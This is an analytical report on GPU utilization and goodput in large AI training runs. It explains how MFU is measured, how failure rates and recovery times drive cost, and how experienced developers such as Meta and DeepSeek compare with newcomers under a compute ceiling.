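# Hardware utilization in large-scale AI training: experienced and first-time teams compared

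## How utilization is measured and why it sets the cost of a training run

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text, code or images well. Software cuts text into word fragments called tokens, which developers feed to the model in batches. For each batch, the chips compute the model's predictions (the forward pass), compute how each parameter should change to improve them (the backward pass), and then update the parameters. This round is called a step. No single chip could hold a large model or finish the work in a useful time, so engineers spread both over thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which exchange partial results over a fast network during every step. The chips work in lockstep, so a straggler, which is a chip or server that still works but runs slowly, makes all the others wait.

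According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a training step for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 20 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, and the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. At that pace, the main phase of training takes about 54 days, or some 235,000 steps.

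Hardware breaks over weeks of training, and it breaks more often in jobs that use more chips. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, cites a Meta run on 16,384 GPUs that had 419 component failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Developers therefore save checkpoints of the training state at intervals. After a failure, they restart from the latest checkpoint and redo whatever the cluster had computed since.

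The cost of a training run is proportional to the chip time it uses, so utilization matters to anyone considering a compute ceiling, a legal or agreed limit on the computation a developer may use to train one model. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Under a fixed ceiling, the leading developers can no longer pull ahead by using more operations on a single model, and a company or country that starts late has a fixed target to reach. The late entrant's cost depends on the ceiling, the price of chip time, and the fraction of the chips' capacity that its engineers turn into training. Only the last of these depends on skill. If a first-time team gets half as much out of each chip as an experienced one, it pays twice as much for the same model, and fewer newcomers can afford to try. No published study has isolated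 the effect of experience. The evidence consists of utilization figures from different teams on different chips, and comparisons between them depend a good deal on how each team calculated its figure.

### From operations to GPU-hours

Every chip has a peak FLOP/s, the maximum rate at which its maker rates it. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of that peak that goes into operations the model mathematically needs, measured while training is running. Google researchers introduced the measure in their paper on the PaLM language model, as NVIDIA (2026) recounts in a technical post of December. The formula is

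$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

An engineer can read the tokens per second off the training log and the peak off a data sheet, but has to calculate the FLOP per token. The usual shortcut is six per active parameter. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Only active parameters count because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion, so the shortcut gives 222 billion FLOP per token.

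In a hypothetical run, a team trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and logs a throughput of 5 million tokens per second. Each token needs 6 × 10^11 FLOP, so the cluster performs 3 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s out of a possible 10^19, an MFU of 30%.

That figure describes the cluster only while it is training. Goodput, the share of a run's wall-clock time spent on steps that end up in the final model, covers the rest: the time that goes into noticing a fault, restarting, and redoing lost steps. If each of Meta's 419 failures had stopped the job and cost 20 minutes in all (the 20 minutes are made up), goodput would have been about 89%. Multiplying MFU by goodput gives the delivered share of peak, the fraction of the chips' rated capacity over the whole run that reaches the model. The cost of a run in GPU-hours, one chip used for one hour,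 then follows:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times 3{,}600 \times \text{MFU} \times \text{goodput}}$$

Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP and the invented team has a goodput of 90%. The team delivers 27% of peak and needs 10.3 million GPU-hours, or 43 days on its 10,000 chips. At €2 per GPU-hour, the price in *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, the run costs about €21 million. A second team on 10,000 identical chips has an MFU of 20% and a goodput of 80%. It delivers 16% of peak and needs 17.4 million GPU-hours, or 72 days, at a cost of about €35 million. The second team's cost is 69% higher, mostly because of its lower MFU.

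The formula fits a real run reasonably well. By the shortcut, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the whole training process on the H800, which has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), so the chips delivered 33% of their peak. By the same shortcut, the 273 billion tokens a day correspond to an MFU of 34.6%. If that daily pace held throughout, lost time and the later fine-tuning stages together took about 4% of the GPU-hours.

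A cost estimate goes wrong when the planner has to guess the utilization. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting ordinary language models into diffusion models (which generate text by refining a whole block at once), estimates the cost of training an earlier diffusion model, LLaDA. Assuming a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40%, it arrives at 77,519 GPU-hours. LLaDA's developers reported 130,000, which implies an MFU of 23.9%. *BYOD* calls this an "implied MFU" and warns that nobody measured it. The figure is closer to the share of peak performance delivered over the whole run, because any restarts included in LLaDA's total also lower it. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) also uses MFU to convert operations to GPU-hours, and takes its range from the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1. Borrowing a figure from an experienced developer is a sensible default, but a first-time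 team that does so assumes it will match that developer's utilization, and its estimate leaves out the gap between them.

### Why one run can have several MFU figures

DeepSeek published two MFU figures for the same 2,048-GPU run, 43.73% and 38.94%, which differ in how they count attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. In a language model each token may look only at the tokens before it, so the model needs only half of the table of token pairs. The higher figure counts the whole table and the lower one counts only that half. The six-per-parameter shortcut leaves the table out. For DeepSeek-V3 the shortcut gives a figure 4 points below the lower official one, though part of that gap may come from extra modules in DeepSeek's count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, adds the attention term back but subtracts the embedding parameters,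 which turn tokens into numbers.

The number format used for the peak affects the utilization figure even more. Chips run faster on shorter numbers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak of NVIDIA's H100 as 989 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,978 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8. DeepSeek trained partly in FP8 but divided by the BF16 peak. Dividing by the FP8 peak would have halved its best utilization figure.

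| How the count is made | MFU of the same DeepSeek-V3 run |
|---|---|
| Whole attention table, BF16 peak | 43.7% |
| Needed half of attention, BF16 peak | 38.9% |
| Six FLOP per active parameter, no attention, BF16 peak | 34.6% |
| Whole attention table, FP8 peak | 21.9% |

DeepSeek reported the figures in the first two rows, and the other two are calculated from its throughput. All four are correct, and the training ran at the same speed throughout.

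Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, handle mixed formats with an effective peak, which averages the peaks according to how many operations run in each format:

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i F_i / P_i}$$

Here F is the number of operations in a format and P is the chip's peak in that format. An H100 that did half its operations in FP8 and half in BF16 would have an effective peak of about 1,319 TFLOP/s. The paper also reports that engineers debugging a 6,144-GPU run switched several times from a mix of formats to BF16 alone. Throughput stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the peak in the denominator had fallen. A first-time team that never gets low-precision training to work could therefore report a higher MFU than a team that does.

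Counting recomputed work, by contrast, can raise the utilization figure by up to a third. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. (This technique is called activation checkpointing and is unrelated to the checkpoints from which a run restarts.) A team that recomputes the whole forward pass does about four units of work per step instead of three. The extra unit keeps the chips busy but does not train the model any further.

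Utilization also depends on when it is measured. *EngGPT2* reports an average of about 21% and a peak of 31% in the best stretches. Pre-training, the main phase of that run, took about 235,000 GPU-hours; at 31% throughout, it would have taken about 159,000. Comparing one team's best stretch with another's average could therefore show a gap of about 50% between two equally good teams. The EngGPT2 developers also estimated how many operations the training had used by multiplying GPU-hours by the hardware's peak speed and by utilization, so any error in utilization causes a proportional error in the compute total.

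### Reading utilization off the chip

Most monitoring tools display a percentage called "GPU utilization", which is a different quantity from MFU. It is the fraction of time in which at least one program is running on the GPU, however little arithmetic that program does, according to *Measuring MFU and job performance*, documentation from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) recorded both quantities while training small language models on one GPU at a time, across six types of GPU. With a single text per batch, MFU was about 1%, while GPU utilization was 40–55% on the NVIDIA chips. On an AMD chip, GPU utilization was 100% at every batch size. With 128 texts per batch, MFU reached 28–44%, but GPU utilization on the NVIDIA chips had levelled off near 90% at much smaller batch sizes. A team that reports 95% GPU utilization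 has therefore shown that its chips were rarely idle, but not how much of their computing capacity it used.

Pedersen and colleagues use a different counter, which tracks the Tensor Cores, the special circuits that do nearly all matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's chips. Matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of a transformer's operations. Their measure, Overall FLOP Utilization, is the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are busy, multiplied by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the cores are busy 40% of the time and the clock runs at 90%, the result is 36%. An operator can compute it without knowing anything about the model or adjusting for the number format, because it depends only on busy cycles and clock speed. In controlled tests on thousands of random matrix multiplications, the measure agreed with true MFU to within about two percentage points, after a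 correction for the padding that the chip adds to odd-sized matrices.

The counter and the MFU reported by the training software agreed less closely on real training jobs. The comparison covered 608 production jobs, run by 26 users on 8 to 5,888 H100s over two weeks in 2025. The averages were almost identical, 25.0% and 25.1%, but the correlation across individual jobs was only 0.53, with a mean error of about 6 points. The correlation rises to 0.78, the figure in the paper's abstract, when the authors remove 82 jobs for which they had found the software's formula to be wrong. Removing the jobs that disagree most is bound to raise a correlation, though a documented bug is a fair reason to remove them. The match was much better for larger jobs, with errors under 5 points for every group on 768 GPUs or more, which are the jobs that resemble a run up to a ceiling.

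One of the two bugs affected a mixture-of-experts model that shrank its data before passing it to the experts. The formula assumed full-size data, so a 288-GPU job reported an MFU of 54.27%, which would have made it one of the best in the fleet, while the counter showed 25.58%. Correcting the formula lowered the MFU to 18.45%, still 7 points below the counter. The other bug affected a model that mixed several kinds of layer. The software treated them all as standard layers and reported 24.51%, while the counter showed 15.56%. Both bugs overstated utilization, and both involved unusual architectures at NVIDIA, which has ample expertise. An outsider who reads a single surprising MFU in a technical report cannot rule out a similar error.

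A robotics team training on 256 GPUs also used the counter to find a loss that no formula would have explained. The reading was lower than the team expected, and they found that someone had left on a debugging option that made the chips keep stopping to check each other's messages. Turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

The 6,144-GPU run covered about 30 days of training in 174 jobs. The correlation between the counter and reported MFU, averaged over each job, was 0.98. This is strong evidence that the counter can rank jobs within one large run. It is weaker evidence that the counter can be used to compare companies, because all the validation comes from NVIDIA staff working on NVIDIA chips.

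A third discrepancy involved an image and video model on 256 GPUs. The software reported an MFU of 26%, while the counter showed 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and the reported figure rose to 33% when the engineers added those operations. Pedersen and colleagues present this as a correction, but 26% was the right MFU under the definitions in NVIDIA's December post, which four of them wrote with another colleague. The post separates MFU, which excludes recomputed operations, from hardware FLOP utilization, which includes every operation the chip executes, so 33% is the hardware figure. The counter measure, which the post renames Tensor Flop Utilization, tracks hardware FLOP utilization, so a team that recomputes heavily will look better on it than its training speed warrants.

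The post also cautions that operations other than matrix multiplication can keep utilization low. In training BERT, an older language model, matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time, and neither measure counts the rest as useful work. A run that divided its time this way could not exceed 61% utilization even if every matrix multiplication ran at the rated peak.

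## What theory predicts about scale, failures and skill

BERT's slow non-matrix operations would limit utilization even on a single chip. Spreading a job over thousands of chips adds losses from communication, waiting and faults. Simple models of these effects show which losses an experienced team could plausibly avoid.

### Why MFU falls as a job spreads over more chips

In the simplest arrangement, each small group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each step, the groups average their parameter changes so the copies stay identical. In the standard ring method, each chip passes pieces of the update to its neighbour, sending about twice the update's size in total regardless of the number of chips. Adding chips therefore shortens the computing part of a step but not the exchange.

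Suppose a training step on 2,000 chips takes 18 seconds of computing and 2 seconds of exchanging data. With the same batch on 4,000 chips, computing takes 9 seconds and the exchange still takes 2, so the share of time spent computing falls from 90% to 82%. On 8,000 chips it falls to 69%, and MFU falls in proportion. Engineers can reduce this loss by running some of the exchange while the chips compute. They can also enlarge the batch so that each chip keeps as much work as before, but beyond some size a larger batch improves the model less per token, and the extra operations still count toward a compute ceiling.

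How much this matters depends on the cluster. In *FFTrainer*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured training on a single server with eight consumer GPUs, where steps took 11 to 77 seconds and used only 1–3% of the network link's capacity. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, managed with Lablup's own software, that trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. When that job went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (apparently per GPU), and the engineers had to rework the parallel layout to recover it.

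The parallel layout is the plan for dividing the work among chips. Engineers can copy the model across groups of chips, split each layer's matrices among several chips, or give different layers to different chips. Splitting matrices requires chips to exchange data within every layer, so it is best done over the fast links inside a server. On the Solar Open cluster, these links carried about 18 times as much data per GPU as the links between servers. A poor layout sends too much traffic over the slow links, and a small test may not reveal the mistake.

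Waiting for stragglers also wastes more time on a larger cluster. If each server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running slowly during a given step, a job on 64 servers meets a slow one in 6% of its steps and a job on 1,024 servers in 64%. A slow network link causes similar delays. In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) simulated exchanges among 16 GPUs and cut the link capacity of one GPU by 50%, 75% and 88%. Each time, the whole exchange slowed to the pace of that link, and rerouting the traffic made it up to 7.1 times faster. Standard communication software plans its routes once, assuming healthy links, so the slowdown can last until somebody notices it.

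A chip can also sit idle while it waits for its own memory. A chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP/s and move 3 × 10^12 bytes per second to and from memory has to perform 333 operations per byte moved to stay busy. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. In a 16-bit format, the chip moves 6n² bytes if it reads both matrices and writes the result once, which gives n/3 operations per byte. Matrices with 1,000 rows are therefore just large enough to keep this chip busy, and with 250 rows it reaches at most a quarter of its peak. Splitting a layer over more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller, so memory losses can also grow with the cluster. Simple additions perform only one operation per six bytes, which limits the chip to 0.05% of its peak.

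Mixture-of-experts models can load chips unevenly, because a component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts, which sit on different chips. If the average expert receives 1,000 tokens and the busiest 1,300, a chip with an average load spends nearly a quarter of that layer's time waiting. The models' small, irregular matrices also need specially written kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. Solar Open's engineers gained 14.5% in performance by skipping unnecessary padding in one kernel and a further 13.7% by correcting a mismatch of number formats in the router.

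*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much such tuning can yield in total. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained two models on 9,600 GPUs and improved the code during the runs. MFU rose by a factor of 1.25 for an ordinary (dense) model and 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model. Both runs started from a version that the developers call naive, so the factors partly reflect a poor starting point. The larger gain for the mixture-of-experts model still makes sense, since published software already handles dense models well and mixture-of-experts models need more custom work.

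### Why failures multiply

Because the chips work in lockstep, a fault in one component usually stops the whole job. If a component fails on average once every m hours, its chance of failing in any one hour is about 1/m. With N components that fail independently, the rate is N times as high, and the mean time between failures of the job is

$$M = \frac{m}{N}$$

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested this relation on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, covering 4 million jobs on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. It held for jobs on more than 32 GPUs. At the less reliable cluster's rate of 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, they project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072. Both figures are extrapolations, since their data stop at about 4,000 GPUs. They also report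 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but the same rate implies about 29 hours.

Multiplying the time between interruptions by the number of GPUs makes clusters of different sizes comparable. The table adds Solar Open and Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a mixture-of-experts language model.

| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
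|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open (B200) | 480 | 56.2 hours | 27,000 |
| Beam (B300) | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |
| Meta's research cluster (A100, projected) | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 29,500 |
| Llama 3 (H100) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |

The figures are surprisingly close across three hardware generations and a 34-fold range of sizes, although the teams did not count the same events. They imply that one GPU, with its share of the servers, network and software, causes a stop every three to six years. A job on 30,000 GPUs would stop every one to two hours. That is a reasonable current estimate, but some clusters do better. Meta's second research cluster had 82,000 GPU-hours per failure, and the faults Wan and colleagues list for ByteDance's two runs work out to roughly 74,000 to 134,000.

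Estimates for larger clusters agree with this range. Lablup cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. Ferrero and colleagues cite an estimate for network links alone. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links loses one in under half an hour. Zhao and colleagues write that a 16,000-GPU cluster has a failure every three hours if each GPU averages 80,000 hours between failures, but those figures give one every five hours.

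### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely wastes work when a fault strikes. Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006 worked out the best compromise for supercomputers, and AI developers still use it. Let C be the time for which one save holds up training, T the time between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes a fraction C/T of the time. A fault strikes on average halfway between two saves, so the job repeats T/2 of work once every M hours. The total fraction lost is

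$$L(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^* = \sqrt{2CM}, \qquad L(T^*) = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{M}}$$

With a failure every 3 hours and saves that take 5 minutes, as Kokolis and colleagues assume, the best interval between saves is 42 minutes and the loss is 24%. Lablup estimates that a save took 18 seconds on the Solar Open cluster. At the same failure rate, saves that short reduce the best interval to about 10 minutes and the loss to 5.8%. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpoints, concludes that the overhead of each save and restore is the real bottleneck and matters more than the choice of interval, because even the best interval leaves a loss that depends on how long a save takes.

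Under the formula, the loss rises slowly as the save interval moves away from the optimum. A team that waits k times too long between saves multiplies its minimum loss by (k + 1/k)/2, which is only 1.25 for k = 2. In its main training phase, Solar Open saved every 133.5 minutes when the optimum was 44.9. This threefold error raised the loss from 1.3% to 2.2%, an increase that matters little on 480 GPUs. On a cluster that failed every 3 hours, the same error would raise the loss from 5.8% to 9.6%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same optimum in minutes per day and reports that its developers used a 48-minute interval.

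The derivation assumes that saves and recoveries are short compared with M, which is not true on very large clusters. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, uses a different formula when restarts take longer than repeated work, and chooses the interval that maximises the share of time the system is available. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) finds that as failures become very frequent, the best interval approaches the mean time between failures.

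### What recovery time costs

Every failure also costs the time R between the fault and the first new step. The job runs for M hours on average and then stands still for R, so the fraction left for training is M/(M + R). With a failure every 3 hours, a 10-minute recovery leaves 180 minutes out of every 190, or about 95%. A 2.5-hour recovery leaves 3 hours out of every 5.5, or about 55%. Saving and repeating work reduce both figures further:

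| Recovery time | Recovery alone | With 18-second saves | With 5-minute saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 89% | 75% |
| 2.5 hours | 55% | 51% | 43% |

These figures assume the best checkpoint interval for each save time. Faster saves help the fast team a good deal, but they cannot make up for the slow team's long recoveries. Zhao and colleagues calculate a 19% loss for a cluster that fails every 3 hours and saves every 30 minutes, if saving takes no time. Their formula gives that result if recovery takes about 24 minutes.

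### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that a job returns to full speed as soon as it restarts, but Beam's job sped up gradually. The median time from a fault to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, about 3% of the 4.7 hours between recoveries. MFU then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal level and 50 minutes to reach 95%, and in 19 cases the job crashed again during this period. Steady MFU was 21%, while the average over all executed steps was 18%. The gradual return to speed therefore reduced the run's computing speed by about a seventh, several times the loss from the median standstill. A goodput figure does not include this reduction.

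Real faults are not fully independent either. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator of cluster reliability, separates random failures, which usually can't be avoided, from systematic ones, which operators avoid by leaving out the servers prone to them. Wan and colleagues find that failures in large jobs typically hit single servers independently, so M = m/N is a fair approximation once the bad servers are removed, but it can be far off before then. On one of Meta's clusters, a 1,024-GPU job failed and went back into the queue 35 times. Over a year, the failure rate on the same cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per thousand server-days as drivers, health checks and network faults changed.

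Some stops are deliberate. In three months of incidents on ByteDance's platform, 17% were manual restarts, in which engineers changed the code or the data. The formulas also treat a team's recovery time and MFU as constants, although both can improve during a run. A relaunch with accumulated fixes raised Beam's goodput from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of its steps. If an inexperienced team learned quickly, most of the losses from its inexperience would come in the first weeks.

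### Which losses skill can cut

Skill can make the most difference in recovery, because engineers can shorten or overlap its steps. In the usual sequence that Zhao and colleagues describe, standard communication software waits ten minutes by default before it treats a silent chip as failed. The cluster then starts new software environments and installs packages, which takes minutes, and reconnects the chips, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. The chips then load the checkpoint. Their system prepares the software in advance and runs the remaining steps in parallel, which cut recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29. They tested it on 128 GPUs, so the gain at full scale is uncertain.

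ByteDance's engineers, who worked at larger scale, have monitoring that detects most infrastructure faults within 10 to 60 seconds. Restarting a job through the ordinary queue took 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384, compared with 46 and 65 seconds when they updated the code in place. The long stops come from faults without a clear error message. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and a GPU that silently miscalculated took over eight hours of testing to find. Teams should save the most time on these faults if they have seen them before or have built tools to isolate suspect machines without a full diagnosis.

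Checkpoint design also affects how much training time is lost. On 16,384 GPUs, a save with the standard method in Megatron, a widely used training library, blocked training for 13 seconds. ByteDance's method blocked it for 0.02 seconds, because it copies data to the servers' own memory and to neighbouring servers while the chips compute. Saving at every step with this method reduced training speed by less than 1%.

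Screening out bad servers affects how often a job fails or slows down. On the Solar Open cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs, mostly because operators suspected them of being slow. The operators did not measure the speed of each step, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing whole sessions. Beam's developers tested every repaired or new server for 2 to 2.5 hours before admitting it. Kernels and parallel layout, which determine much of the MFU loss, are also engineering choices.

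Other losses depend mainly on what a team buys. A chip's memory bandwidth is fixed, and good kernels can only make better use of it. Chip generation also affects reliability. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which the H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. The provider is responsible for power. Several power events took down Beam's entire fleet, and most of the servers that crashed without warning did so because of power faults.

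Beam's software faults were more avoidable. A bug in one version of NVIDIA's communication library left jobs hanging when a network card failed, and the team used a workaround until a newer version fixed it. Security credentials also expired mid-run and crashed the job. Skill can also reduce losses from less avoidable faults, since a team that recovers quickly loses less to a power fault and an experienced buyer may choose a better provider.

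### Two predictions

If these models are right, the gap between experienced and first-time teams should grow with cluster size. Suppose two teams use the same chips at the same MFU, with one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours. The experienced team recovers in 10 minutes and the newcomer in 2.5 hours. Leaving out saves and repeated steps, the gap develops as follows:

| GPUs | Time between failures | Experienced team trains | Newcomer trains | Newcomer's extra cost |
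|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 58.6 hours | 99.7% of the time | 96% | 4% |
| 4,096 | 7.3 hours | 98% | 75% | 31% |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 92% | 42% | 117% |

Experience does not remove the effect of scale. Kim and colleagues calculate that at 131,072 GPUs, with Meta's projected failure rate, even 88-second recoveries would take up 10.6% of the time. A newcomer with a fixed compute ceiling can instead use fewer chips for longer. On 4,096 chips instead of 10,000, the hypothetical run from the cost example would take 105 days instead of 43, but faults would be less than half as frequent. Data showing the same goodput gap on 500 GPUs as on 16,000 would count against the prediction.

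The models also predict that teams should differ most in recovery time. Recovery can take half a minute or most of a working day, depending on preparation and diagnosis, whereas ByteDance's tuning raised MFU by 25% to 58% even from a naive start. But a large gap in recovery time may cost less than a smaller gap in MFU. On 512 GPUs, the fifteenfold recovery gap in the table adds 4% to the newcomer's cost, while a 1.25-fold MFU advantage for the experienced team would add 25%. On 16,384 GPUs, the recovery gap costs more. A fair test therefore has to compare recovery times directly, on clusters of similar size, and measure MFU separately.

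## What experienced developers report about their own runs

Testing these predictions requires figures for both experienced and first-time teams. Google, Meta, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Baidu have published figures for selected runs, but seldom both MFU and goodput for the same run. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Run | Year | Chip | Chips | Model type | MFU | Goodput | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
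| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | TPU v4 | about 6,000 | Dense | 46% | – | Model operations only |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 2022 | A100 | 992 | Dense | – | about 44% | Ideal days divided by actual days |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 2023 | A100 | 2,048 | Dense | 49% | – | Outsiders' calculation from published speed |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2023 | TPU v4 | – | – | – | 97% | Largest job, up from 85% |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 2024 | H100 | 8,192 to 16,384 | Dense | 38–43% | above 90% | BF16 peak; useful training time over elapsed time |
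| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | Mixture-of-experts | 39% or 44% | – | BF16 peak; half or all of the attention table |
| ByteDance, two models | 2025 | H100 generation | 9,600 | One dense, one mixture-of-experts | relative only | up to 97% | Productive time over elapsed time |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 2025 | – | – | Mixture-of-experts | up to 47% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | TPU v5p | several pods of 8,960 | Mixture-of-experts | – | about 89% | Calculated from computing time and repeated steps |
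| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | H100 | about 32,000 | Mixture-of-experts | 39% | – | BF16-equivalent peak |

Comparisons usually start with PaLM because Google introduced MFU with it. LLaMA's 49% MFU comes from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which calculates it from Meta's published speed of 380 tokens per second per GPU.

### What it takes to reach 40%

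Meta gave the fullest account of a large run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its dense 405-billion-parameter model, Llama 3 405B, reached an MFU of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the number of GPUs, so each group of GPUs had half as much work per step. The expected loss in utilization was small, and the larger cluster still trained about 1.9 times as fast. MFU fell to 38% when Meta lengthened the training sequences from 8,192 tokens to 131,072.

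Holding the loss to two points took a lot of custom engineering. Meta's engineers divided the model in four ways at once and kept the heaviest traffic inside single servers. They wrote one tool to estimate memory use and another to project the speed of a layout before trying it. They also modified NVIDIA's communication library and removed one layer each from the model's first and last stages so that those stages would not hold up the others. They freed enough memory to train on the shorter texts without recomputing anything.

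The job scheduler took the network's layout into account, which mattered because the links between the largest groups of servers had only a seventh of full capacity. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), placing a job on random servers of a 512-GPU cluster can slow it by a factor of two to three. A first-time team could avoid that mistake with little effort if it knew about the problem.

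DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. Its connections inside a server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the engineers therefore avoided splitting matrices across chips during training. They also changed the model so that each token could use experts on at most four of the eight servers that held them, which reduced traffic on the slow network between servers. A new team that copies a standard model design onto standard software cannot adapt the model to its hardware in this way.

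In the paper's breakdown of each training step, about 2.1 seconds, or 10%, went to pipeline bubbles, when chips holding one part of the model sit idle waiting for chips holding another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the usual loss at 15–25% for a four-stage pipeline. That is a rough textbook figure, and DeepSeek's pipeline may have had a different length, but the comparison suggests that good scheduling recovers several points of MFU.

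An experienced team can save money on its network without changing MFU, so MFU doesn't capture all of its skill. DeepSeek trained the model on two network layouts and got the same throughput to within 0.1%. By the paper's estimate, the layout DeepSeek favoured costs $4,390 per connected device, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network.

TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) reports an MFU of "up to 47%", which Baidu says it reached while pre-training its largest ERNIE 4.5 language model, with 47 billion active parameters. If 47% is from the best stretch of the run, the average may have been much lower, as it was for EngGPT2.

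A high MFU on a small cluster also doesn't prove skill. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56% on 128 H100s, more than any large run in the table. It also reports 70% relative to 794.5 TFLOP/s, the fastest matrix multiplication anyone had measured on the chip, instead of the rated 989. By that standard, Llama 3's 41% would be about 50%.

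### How recovery improved

Goodput has changed far more than MFU. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes Meta's training of OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. At the run's MFU, training should have taken about 25 days, but it took about 57, so goodput was roughly 44%. The survey attributes all of the difference to failures, though some of it may have come from slow stretches or from steps the team discarded because the model was training badly.

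Meta's records list more than 40 interruptions in two weeks of the OPT run, or at least one per 8,300 GPU-hours. Llama 3 had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, and Meta had also become much faster at recovering. Over 54 days, Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones, yet effective training time stayed above 90%. The run therefore lost less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption, including time spent saving checkpoints and repeating steps. If OPT's interruptions continued at the same rate for all 57 days, that run lost nearly five hours per interruption.

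This is close to a before-and-after comparison of the same company, and the later run used 16 times as many GPUs. It is not a clean test of experience, since Meta had also changed its chips, data centres and much of its software. Still, Meta lost the most time per stop in the run where it had the least practice, as the theory in the last section would predict.

Hardware caused most of the 419 unexpected stops in 54 days of Llama 3 training. GPUs and their memory accounted for 268 of them, or 64%. (The paper gives 58.7%, which does not match its own counts.) Software bugs accounted for 54, or 13%. An inexperienced team with the same machines would presumably have had most of the hardware faults too, but it might have lacked the automation that let Meta's engineers make only three significant manual interventions.

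Google reports a similar improvement between its own runs. According to *Gemini* (2023), engineers training the original Gemini models kept copies of the model's state in other machines' memory instead of relying on checkpoints in storage. After a hardware fault, the job recovered from an intact copy. Goodput on the largest job rose from 85% to 97%, so the share of time lost fell from 15% to 3%.

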